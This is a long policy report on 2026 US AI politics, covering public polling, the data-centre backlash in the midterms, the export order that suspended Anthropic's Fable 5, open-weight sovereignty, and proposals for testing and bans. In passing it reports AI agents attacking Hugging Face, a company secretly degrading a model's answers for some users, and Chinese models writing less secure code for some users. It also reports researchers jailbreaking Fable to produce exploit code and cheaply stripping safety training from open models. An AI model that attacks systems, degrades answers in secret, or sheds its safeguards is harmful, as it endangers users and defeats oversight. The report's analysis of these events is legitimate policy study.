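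| Los Angeles Times | Published October 2026, US adults | How important several aims are for the government | About 8 in 10 rated human control extremely or very important, and slightly under half rated competing with China that highly |

Some of these questions made the careful option easy to choose. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution, and its careful option included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists, which few people would oppose. Fox News offered a "careful" option without naming anything people would have to give up. Change Research's question is more useful because it included a possible downside of being careful.

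Many Americans want the US both to lead in AI and to be careful with it, when they aren't made to choose. In March 2025 Change Research found majorities in favour of keeping America's lead and slowing China down. People can consistently want American AI to improve more slowly than it does now but still faster than China's, if they expect China to slow down as well. They may also not have thought about the trade-off.

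Talking about the race may win support from some people. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that a plurality of Americans thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater danger to their safety than rapid development at home. It concluded that the Chinese threat could soften support for restrictions, although only a minority wanted rapid development. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans thought American leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The share was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30.

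Americans also don't feel they are winning. In the same survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that 15% were confident their country would have the most advanced AI in ten years. This pessimism could make people more willing to accept sacrifices to catch up, or persuade them that the sacrifices are pointless.

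Researchers could test this directly by describing the same proposed data centre to two randomly chosen groups and telling only one that America needed it to beat China. If that group was more hostile to the data centre, the race framing would be causing some of the backlash. If it was friendlier, leaders would be gaining support from the framing, at least in the short term. None of the polls in the table included such an experiment.

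*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the closest available test, an experiment in seven countries in which people judged packages of AI rules whose features the researchers varied. On average, they preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. Competition with China was not among the features reported, so the experiment can't settle whether a race causes a backlash, but it does suggest that caution about AI isn't only an American reaction to American slogans.

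### Data centres and the November elections

Data centres are a part of the race that people can see from their homes. In a May 2026 Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In a February and March survey of 1,330 people, 38% expected AI to have a bad effect on household bills such as electricity and water, and 14% expected a good one (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026)).

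International Business Times Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports that campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on advertisements about data centres in the general election, nearly all of them negative. Voters passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres. Texas, a centre of the building boom, elected as governor Gina Hinojosa, who wants to pause new data centres, end the industry's tax breaks and make developers pay the full cost of their electricity. The pause was still a proposal after the election, but Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short moratoria that might affect about 45% of the country's planned expansion.

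If Goldman Sachs is right, a backlash could slow American AI more than the safety rules that officials rejected for fear of slowing it. That would be a serious drawback of racing without public consent, even for someone who cares only about staying ahead of China.

The Senate contest in South Carolina comes closest to the critics' story. Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called the Republican senator, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about a data centre than about the cost of living. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Building the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections), spent $4.8 million on the race to help Graham. She lost with 46.5% of the vote.

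Building the Future is closely linked to Leading the Future, a network that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, support. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that most of the competitive candidates the network backed lost, but dozens of its safer choices won. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that a rival group, Public First, called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First wants stricter rules and has received at least $20 million from Anthropic. AI money therefore funded both sides, and some candidates won with Public First's support, so the losses are hard to read as a rejection of every AI company.

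Newsweek scored members of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost (87%) were boosters. How strongly this suggests that voters punished boosters depends on how many of the Republicans at risk were boosters. Suppose 100 House Republicans faced close contests and 87 of them were boosters. If 15 of the 100 lost for reasons unrelated to AI, about 13 of the losers would still be boosters. Republicans also supported data centres much more than Democrats did, averaging 3.64 against 1.97 on that issue, so any swing against their party would remove supporters of data centres.

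Miller and colleagues describe a strong national swing against Republicans, and Newsweek lists Trump's record, the cost of living and corruption among the main issues. A fairer test would measure whether boosters lost more ground than other Republicans in similar seats.

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, a large share for an issue that hardly featured in earlier elections. But the question combined AI with data centres, and people don't always know why they voted as they did.

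The local measures are better evidence of opposition to data centres, because voters could reject the buildings without choosing between two parties. They are not votes against the race itself, since a voter might want America to beat China and still want the data centre built in another county.

The race could still have contributed by speeding up construction. In July 2025 the administration promised global dominance and fast-tracked data centres through a plan and executive orders. If officials overrode local objections in order to win the race, higher electricity bills would be partly an effect of the race and not a separate explanation for the backlash. However, companies expected the data centres to be profitable and would have built many of them anyway. Nobody has measured how many they built only because of the race.

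### Did the warnings turn people against AI?

Americans were wary of AI before the United States adopted its dominance strategy in 2025. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Sam Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith were already warning about authoritarian rivals at the time, so the race can't be ruled out as a cause. The larger change since 2023 is that politicians have learned to use the issue to win votes.

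Polls provide fairly good evidence that people expect the gains from AI to go to a few. Dataconomy reports a 2026 poll for *The Economist* in which 64% doubted that the benefits would be widespread and only 8% thought it very likely that everyone would benefit. Respondents thought high earners and technology companies were more likely to gain. In the Fox News poll, 44% expected AI to increase income inequality over five years and 20% expected it to reduce it. But workers can fear losing their jobs to AI without having heard of any race with China.

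In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that Dario Amodei's warnings had fuelled the public's dislike of AI and opposition to data centres. He feared that this would damage American leadership, and he asked Amodei to present AI more positively.

Amodei replied that warnings from him or other AI leaders were not the main cause. He called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and said that a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not fix it, according to Kahn. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises, such as curing cancer. Both men have a stake in the argument, since Baker invests in technology and Amodei would rather not take the blame for his industry's unpopularity.

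The evidence doesn't fully support either of them. Voters tend to worry more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress. This counts against Baker, since Amodei's most frightening warnings are about catastrophe. But Amodei has also warned about jobs, and in the AP-NORC poll about as many people cared about human control as about protecting workers.

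Amodei is right that trust is low. In a December 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans agreed that such companies had too much influence over AI policy (Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025)). However, Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, which was down from 31% a year earlier but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. In the seven-country study, people who thought AI was very risky were more likely to support regulation, while trust in technology firms made no significant difference. This partly supports Baker, although people may have judged AI risky from their own experience or from the news.

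Like Amodei, employees of AI companies gave warnings. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had the support of two AI policy non-profits and more than 1,300 signatories. It came out on 28 July, four days after the open letter in favour of open weights. According to Truthout, the signatories warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make development too fast for society to understand or control. They wanted the American government to act before competition made joint restraint impossible.

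Baker could cite this letter as more of the talk that scares the public. The letter also supports the second step of the backlash argument, because people who work in the race say in it that competition makes it hard for any company to be careful alone. It came less than three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so someone who became afraid of AI that month might have been reacting to the attack. More optimistic talk from executives would not have prevented that fear.

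OpenAI seems to think better presentation will help. After the midterms it was reportedly planning a publicity campaign that would rename data centres "AI compute campuses". A new name might help if people dislike data centres because of how companies talk about them, but it wouldn't lower the electricity bills that some families blame on them.

The race probably causes some of the backlash, mostly by speeding up data center construction and giving officials a reason to reject regulation. There is more direct evidence that worries about jobs and household costs contribute, because people name these worries themselves. The new Congress may produce more investigations than laws, at least at first, since Trump can still veto bills. Many of the most immediate decisions will therefore fall to states and towns, where the main issue is usually the data center itself.

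### Would publishing weights help?

Open release could weaken the third step of the argument. If a clinic, a school and a small factory can adapt a model without paying one of a few large companies, AI looks less like something that billionaires own and everyone else pays for. The July letter's promise to keep the gains out of "a few hands" addresses this worry.

Open weights would do little about the other complaints. Someone still has to run the models, and the industry may need more data centres if lower prices lead people to use more AI. Cheaper models could also make it easier for employers to replace staff, and workers who lose their jobs to a free Chinese model are unlikely to be less angry than those who lose them to Claude.

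The public may not see open release as a safeguard. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, 63% thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. Publishing a model's weights makes it available in every country at once. TIME reported that the polling suggested broad scepticism about open-source AI, though many respondents may not have known what it was. Opinion may have changed since, because most of the best-known open models are now Chinese.

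A serious misuse of an open model could do more political damage than years of lower prices could repair. People would notice a criminal using one to shut down a hospital much more than they notice one making their clinic's software cheaper. Officials couldn't switch the model off, and its developer might be in another country. Voters would probably blame whoever had allowed the release, and they might demand rules for models that had nothing to do with the attack. Scott Alexander similarly expects governments to react very strongly to the first real disaster.

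Closed models pose this danger too, as OpenAI's agents showed in July. But after an accident with a closed model, the developer can stop the system and a court can fine the company, which gives people some reason to think somebody is in charge. With an open model, most of that reassurance has to come before release. A developer that publishes its test results and holds back any model that fails the tests would have a better answer for angry voters than one that only promised to spread the benefits.

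## Do other countries turn to open models when access depends on one nation?

Unlike Americans, people in other countries can't vote against the US government if they dislike its decisions about AI. In June 2026, an order from Washington cut them off for more than two weeks from the best model on general sale. The order made governments look harder for alternatives, including open-weight models. There is little evidence so far that countries have switched to open models because of it, and those that do switch still depend on others for chips and for the next model.

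### What Washington ordered in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went to around 50 organisations for defensive security work, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Three days later, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department, which Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes as an order to suspend access for every foreign national, in or outside the United States, including those among its own employees.

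Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, technically imposed a licence requirement, though many people called it a ban. Anthropic needed the department's permission before giving access to anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or to any organisation incorporated abroad. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

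Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide by midnight because it couldn't check users' nationality, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The letter had not ordered the company to cut off Americans. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Accounts differ on how long the restriction lasted, partly because the government eased it in stages. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the dates.

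| Date | Event | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both | The public (Fable); selected partners (Mythos) |
| 12 June | Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign nationals | No customers |
| 26 June | Department exempts listed organisations for Mythos | Those organisations, all American |
| 30 June | Department lifts the controls on both | No change until the next day |
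| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | Fable users worldwide; Mythos partners in stages |

The controls lasted 18 days, and most Fable users were without it for slightly longer. Customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services may have waited longer than that, because Anthropic promised only to restore that access as quickly as possible. The 26 June letter, which Tech Policy Press quotes, also exempted the listed organisations' foreign employees, so a French engineer at one of them could use Mythos again while most Americans were still waiting for Fable.

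### A disputed reason and an untested power

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding, and that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had asked the company to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes without giving details, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

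Anthropic later tested eight other models, and all of them could produce the exploit, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, an older relative of K3. If these tests are right, the order took Fable away from its customers without removing the ability that had worried officials. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised to give the government earlier access to future models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had also agreed to work on "protocols and standards".

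The order's legal basis is doubtful too. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if there is a "release" of that technology. Fable users send questions and receive answers without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to call this a release, though the government might cite the risk of distillation. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

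Weights probably count as technology under these rules, but the rules exempt software that is already widely available, so an open-weight model should be hard to control after publication.

### How Britain reacted

The Next Web reported that Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption. The immediate harm was small because Fable was only a few days old and few organisations had come to rely on it, as Key (2026) notes in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*. She was more worried that British companies would fall behind American rivals if such orders became common.

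Other restrictions followed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached the public 12 days late, although British customers got it the same day as everyone else, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4*. The White House later asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testers. It withdrew the request in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan was confident that the testers would keep their access, but told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

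The British government also ordered an urgent review of the effects of losing access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that officials wanted to estimate the economic damage and the cybersecurity risk. One government source said that losing access for even a few weeks would hurt the economy.

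Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the June order somewhat encouraging. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, so the US government couldn't cut off its allies without cutting off its own companies. This protection may not last, because American developers now have good reason to learn to check nationality. Martin also warned that the United States could use access as leverage.

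Most of Britain's spending on its own AI predates the order, so the order can't have caused it, though it did give ministers a better argument for it. The government had already set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that invests in British start-ups, according to a progress report on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. It had also launched a £1.1 billion hardware plan earlier in June. According to University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, this includes £750 million for a national supercomputer due in 2030, £400 million of it for specialised chips.

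In October the British government's science advisers warned that the country could become a "high-value AI customer" with little influence over the technology. Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that they recommended keeping access to the world's best models while developing some abilities at home, possibly including a publicly governed British model. Researchers at the University of Surrey want governments to negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Under both proposals, Britain would keep using American models.

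### Does a restriction speed up the search for alternatives?

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team and now runs an AI education company, expects the June order to push countries towards open models. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Ng (2026) compares it to earlier supply disputes. In his account, China made slow progress in chipmaking for decades and sped up only when the United States restricted its access, and American efforts to find other sources of rare-earth minerals accelerated after China threatened to withhold them. He argues that a country that has lost access to AI overnight will invest more in alternatives such as open source.

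Ng blames Anthropic as well as the government. The company had secretly weakened Fable's answers for some AI researchers, and Ng thinks both episodes made developers doubt whether they could safely build on any closed model. He concedes that frontier models are hard to train, so the extra investment may not succeed.

His comparisons support the claim that restrictions increase investment, but they also show how long the results can take. By Bessent's estimate, in late 2026 China was still many years behind in making its own chips. Software spreads faster than chip factories. A country can download an open-weight model in an afternoon, but it takes longer to build the data centres and train the staff to use it well.

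Some anecdotal evidence supports Ng. James Drayson, who runs the British company Locai Labs, says recent policy shocks have prompted organisations in Britain and "other worried nation states" to move back to running models on their own premises (Computer Weekly's *OpenUK calls for a UK version of the Linux Foundation*). He is an AI supplier and offers no figures.

The effect of the order would be hard to measure even with good figures. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 15 days after Fable came back, so a British company that moved to open weights that summer might have been worried about Washington or might have wanted a cheaper model. Some countries had also turned to Chinese models before the order. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its model for South-East Asian languages built on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions had used models from Meta and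 Google.

### What download counts can show

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Kaffee and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of downloads. It covers the weekly download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025, about 2.2 billion downloads, and records who developed each model. Over the final year, Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads and American developers for just under 16%. Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their earlier share, partly to Chinese companies and partly to independent developers and online communities, many of whom adapt or compress other people's models.

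The data end ten months before the June order, so they can't show how anyone responded to it. Figures from 2026 suggest that China's position is stronger among large models. Chinese laboratories had nearly four times the American share of tokens on OpenRouter in the latest figures, and American organisations based most of their large open models on Chinese ones.

Downloads are a weak measure of use because the amount of use per download varies widely. A hospital group might download a model once and let 10,000 employees use it. A programmer's automated test might download a tiny model 500 times a day, adding about 15,000 downloads a month with no users outside the office. Small models are easy to download repeatedly, which may help explain why they account for so many downloads. Hugging Face's counts also miss many users in mainland China, who can't easily reach the site and often use Alibaba's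 ModelScope instead.

The national shares also group downloads by the developer's country, not the user's. If a Kenyan bank and a Californian start-up both download Qwen, both downloads count towards China's share. So even a large rise in that share wouldn't show whether the countries switching were those that feared losing access to American models.

Influence is even harder to measure, because it depends more on how much people need a model's next version than on how many people have the model. Counting adaptations is therefore more informative than counting downloads, since a company that has spent months adapting a model has a reason to want its successor. The company could still switch to a competitor if the next version were worse or had a stricter licence.

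### How much independence does a download give?

Many governments want "sovereignty" in AI, but *Locked in*, from the British think tank IPPR, says it is unclear how much control they can achieve. Downloading a model solves the problem that Fable's users had in June. If a British hospital runs Kimi K3 on its own machines, neither the US nor the Chinese government can turn it off.

A downloaded model protects a hospital less if the hospital rents the machines that run it. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, has warned that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services must obey American law, including demands for data stored in Britain. An American cloud company might also have to stop serving a foreign customer, whichever country's model the customer runs. A country that wants protection from an American order therefore needs hosts outside American control as well as a downloaded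 model.

Those hosts still need chips, and most of the suitable ones are American designs made in Taiwan. Britain's most powerful computer, Isambard-AI, contains 5,400 Nvidia chips, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. This dependence gives Washington slower leverage than it had over Fable, because installed chips keep working after an export order. Britain would feel the shortage when it wanted to replace old machines or serve more people.

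Users in other countries may never get a successor to Moonshot's K3. Beijing was reportedly considering export limits in July, and Moonshot could stop publishing its models for commercial reasons. Users would keep K3, but an ageing model would be a poor defence against attackers with newer tools. But users could switch to Mistral in France or to an American open-weight developer, and having suppliers in several countries may protect them more than any one model does.

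China's content rules can also affect models that people use abroad. The 2023 rules require AI services for the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They don't apply to a British company running a model in Britain, but a developer that offers the same model in both countries has reason to train it to satisfy Chinese authorities. In September 2025 the American government's testing centre, CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which wants American models to succeed, so tests by another country would be useful.

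Someone with a model's weights can try to reduce such a bias. Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* describes a method that a British team tried on an open model. The researchers first found patterns of activity inside the model associated with unwanted behaviour. They then used an algorithm to search for changes to the weights that would weaken those patterns without damaging the model's useful abilities. Finally, they trained the model to prefer answers that followed a written set of principles.

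This works best on behaviour that people know to look for. A refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre is easy to notice, but a slight slant in answers about trade disputes could go unnoticed for years, particularly if nobody outside the company can inspect the training data. An American service can also be slanted, and its customers can't edit the model's weights to correct it.

### Britain's choice of dependence

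A British hospital or bank could use an American service, run Chinese weights, or wait for a national model. The best-developed plan for a national model is Lumen Sovereign, from the British start-up Cosine. BT, HSBC and the defence company BAE support the project, but The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* reports that they have signed memoranda instead of contracts and that Cosine has yet to build the model. Cosine plans to make its own training data instead of adapting an existing open model, according to Tech.eu (2026). This should keep another country's content rules out of the model, but it will take longer and cost more.

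| | Fable 5 | Kimi K3 on British-owned machines | Lumen Sovereign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop the current version? | Anthropic or Washington, within hours | No foreign government directly | No foreign government directly, if it runs in Britain |
| Who decides whether there is a successor? | Anthropic, with pressure from Washington | Moonshot, with pressure from Beijing | Cosine and its backers |
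| Whose chips does it need? | American designs, which Anthropic arranges | Mostly American designs, which Britain must buy | Mostly American designs, which Britain must buy |
| Who shapes its answers? | Anthropic | Moonshot under Chinese rules, but users can alter it | Cosine |
| How capable is it? | Among the best | Close on many tasks, weaker at cyber work | Unknown |

Britain could probably train a respectable model with its existing computers, but not one at the frontier. If each of Isambard-AI's 5,400 chips can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that, the whole machine performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, it could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in about a month and one like GPT-5 in nearly a year. The machine could do nothing else during that time, and neither figure includes failed experiments.

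Money is also a constraint. The Sovereign AI Unit has £500 million (about $670 million) in total, while Amodei expected a single frontier training run to cost at least $5 billion by now. The unit has already spread its support across many companies and has given Cosine and five others time on public supercomputers, according to the UK government.

It would make sense for most British organisations to use the best American service and keep a tested open-weight model ready in case they lose access. They would need to prepare in advance, because a hospital that downloads K3 only after an export order won't have the machines or trained staff to run it. A national model would be most useful where neither foreign option is acceptable, such as defence work on networks not connected to the internet. A government could share the cost by building a public model with other countries.

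### Sharing or a bid for influence?

The Chinese government presents open models as a way to share AI with countries that can't build their own. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries, and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation.

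The June order made this offer more attractive. An American company can sell a developing country a better model than K3, but Washington has shown that it might cut off access. A government with the K3 weights could keep using them even after a quarrel with Beijing.

The Republican chairmen who investigated Chinese AI in November see the same offer as an attempt to create dependence, like the cheap Huawei equipment that American carriers later had to remove. The comparison is weaker for a model that a country runs itself, since the country can test and alter it, and can replace it more easily than thousands of radio masts. The comparison is stronger if the country also buys Chinese cloud services and builds its public services around a model that only a Chinese company can update.

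Sharing an open model can help the people who receive it and also be a way to gain influence. The Trump administration openly wants other countries to adopt American open models as their standard. Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to publish their models. Foreign customers who wouldn't send confidential data to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on their own machines, and some may later pay for a service.

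Beijing's motives will be easier to judge when openness works against China's interests. China gives up little by letting Moonshot publish a model that is behind the best American ones. If a Chinese laboratory took the lead, publishing its model would give those capabilities to everyone, including the American armed forces, and Chinese officials would have the same reasons to restrict the model that American officials had in June.

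## What would bans, tests and tiered release do to the balance of power?

American officials spent the summer of 2026 debating a ban on Chinese models, and in October Chinese officials drafted restrictions of their own. Other people would prefer to test models before release, publish only the less capable ones, or control the chips. Each of these measures shifts power from some people to others.

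### Five questions for every proposal

1. Does it strengthen the leading firms, by removing competitors or imposing costs that only a large company can bear?
2. Does it strengthen the government over its own citizens?
3. How does it treat other countries, which might lose access or gain a say in the rules?
4. Does it reduce serious misuse, or do only law-abiding people follow it?
5. Who authorised it, and who can reverse it?

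How people judge these policies depends partly on which risk they fear most, so the answers can't be combined into a single score. Someone who mostly fears an engineered pandemic may accept a stronger regulator than someone who mostly fears a police state would.

### A ban on business use of Chinese models

The American government could keep businesses away from Chinese open models by using the Entity List or by making hosts liable for security breaches. Officials considered both in 2025. Axios reports that they also weighed supply-chain restrictions and a public warning, issued partly by the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying. Liability might work like a ban for small hosts, which couldn't pay for the damage if a hospital network collapsed, so perhaps only the largest cloud companies would still offer Kimi K3.

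The best argument for a ban is that it would protect the businesses themselves. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that independent tests found Chinese models far easier than American ones to hijack or to talk out of their safeguards. Several also wrote less secure code for some users than for others. A bank that relied on such a model could install security flaws without noticing. (The institute is a free-market think tank that wants American open models to replace Chinese ones.)

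The ban would be easy to evade. Criminals would ignore it, and a company could adapt Alibaba's Qwen and rename it. Tse and colleagues describe ways to infer which model a variant descends from, but someone can defeat them with some effort. If officials did trace the ancestry of American models, they would find Chinese weights in most of the large open ones from early 2026. A ban that covered adaptations would therefore restrict American developers too.

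Amodei makes the strongest objection, that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping attackers. A ban would also put American businesses at a disadvantage, because their foreign competitors could keep using the cheaper models. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in a Chinese state-affiliated newspaper, quotes Chinese experts who said that restrictions wouldn't halt China's progress. They have an interest in saying so, but under a ban on use, Chinese developers would keep their chips and researchers even though they would lose customers.

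Supporters can respond by limiting the ban to government systems and critical infrastructure, where a hidden flaw would do the most harm. The House committee chairmen proposed roughly this in November. A government that refuses to run Chinese models on its own computers is acting as a customer, so it needs less justification than one that tells a private business what software to use. A later president could lift either kind of ban.

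### Testing before release

Amodei would test all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, and let the results settle how much risk openness adds. A compulsory system might work like this:

1. The developer reports how much compute it used and how the model scored on a few standard tests. Less capable models need no further testing.
2. Testers measure how far the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and whether it pursues aims its developers did not intend.
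3. If the developer wants to publish the weights, the testers also act as attackers. They retrain the model to remove its safeguards and measure it again.
4. They compare the results with what people can already do using other models.
5. A regulator approves the release, asks for changes or refuses.

Testers have to attack an open-weight model because its safeguards are easy to remove. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model with less than $200 of compute. Tse and colleagues report that people have also defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, in some cases by training it on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better, since nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned, but a user can still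 supply the missing information in a prompt.

A model that is safe enough to sell as a monitored service might be too dangerous to publish, so the same test could have unequal results. Tse and colleagues therefore want lower capability thresholds for open weights. Near the frontier, a rule that applied to everyone would favour closed developers, which is probably the strongest objection from people worried about concentrated power. But the difference in risk is real. A fair regulator would also examine the dangers specific to closed models, such as theft of the weights and misuse by the company's staff.

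A developer could avoid the tests by publishing its model in a country that doesn't require them, which is why Amodei thinks China would have to take part. The developer could also keep the model for itself, so pre-release testing would not cover the secret military model that he fears most.

### A DMV for AI?

David Sacks used the phrase "DMV for AI" to express a worry about delay, which Mark Zuckerberg shares. In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" and says that America could lose its leadership because of a month's delay. If open models trail closed ones by four months, holding back every American closed release for a month would cut the gap between released models to three months. Developers would lose a month of sales, but they could keep training their next models while testers examined the current ones.

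Sacks's comparison also points to a disadvantage for smaller developers, because a company with billions in revenue can survive a delay that would bankrupt a start-up. The usual answer is to exempt smaller developers. The industry proposals that Anthropic welcomed in July would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

The effect of an exemption from testing depends on whether it is based on the company's size or the model's capability. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was a little over $200 million in May. If the rule exempted every company below $500 million in revenue, the threshold in California's SB 53, Moonshot could publish a model close to the frontier without testing it. An exemption based on capability would require tests for Moonshot's K3 but not for a university's small model. Testing would still be expensive for a small company that built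 a very capable model, so the government should probably pay for it.

If testers have too little money, models will probably have to queue for approval. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the American government's testing centre, now called CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The American centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. According to two former officials, the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. A president could then press the centre to clear a friendly company's model or delay a critic's. An AI regulator would need published rules, like those driving-licence offices apply, as well as a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal.

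### What American law requires

American federal law doesn't require such a test. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to design a voluntary system. A developer may ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.

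The order says that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing for developing, publishing or releasing models. Trump had put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from Sacks and others in the industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Even the voluntary version puts some pressure on developers, because the government is an important customer. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the public usually gets a model only after the trusted partners do, so the total delay can exceed 30 days.

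The order doesn't mention open weights. Officials covered them in the framework they finished in August, but the White House chose not to publish it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. Outsiders know about the framework only from people who attended briefings on 4 August, and their accounts differ.

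Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) also reports that open-weight models were exempt, but adds that officials were considering including them. Both accounts could be accurate, since officials can exempt open models now while considering whether to include them later.

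The difference hardly matters for K3, which was already public and came from a company unlikely to volunteer. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for K3 or Qwen, and that officials were treating restrictions on Chinese models separately, as a matter of access and government purchasing. The framework therefore neither bans nor tests Chinese open models.

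Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy favours the big companies that have read the rules, and notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the public doesn't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners are. Allies face uncertainty too, since Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) says it is unclear whether a foreign government can be one of those partners. Small developers may be exempt today, but they can't prepare to meet the standard later without seeing it.

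Six large companies, including Meta and Anthropic, have accepted a separate voluntary accord with the White House. On 3 December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act partly exempts open-source developers. A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation required of other developers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

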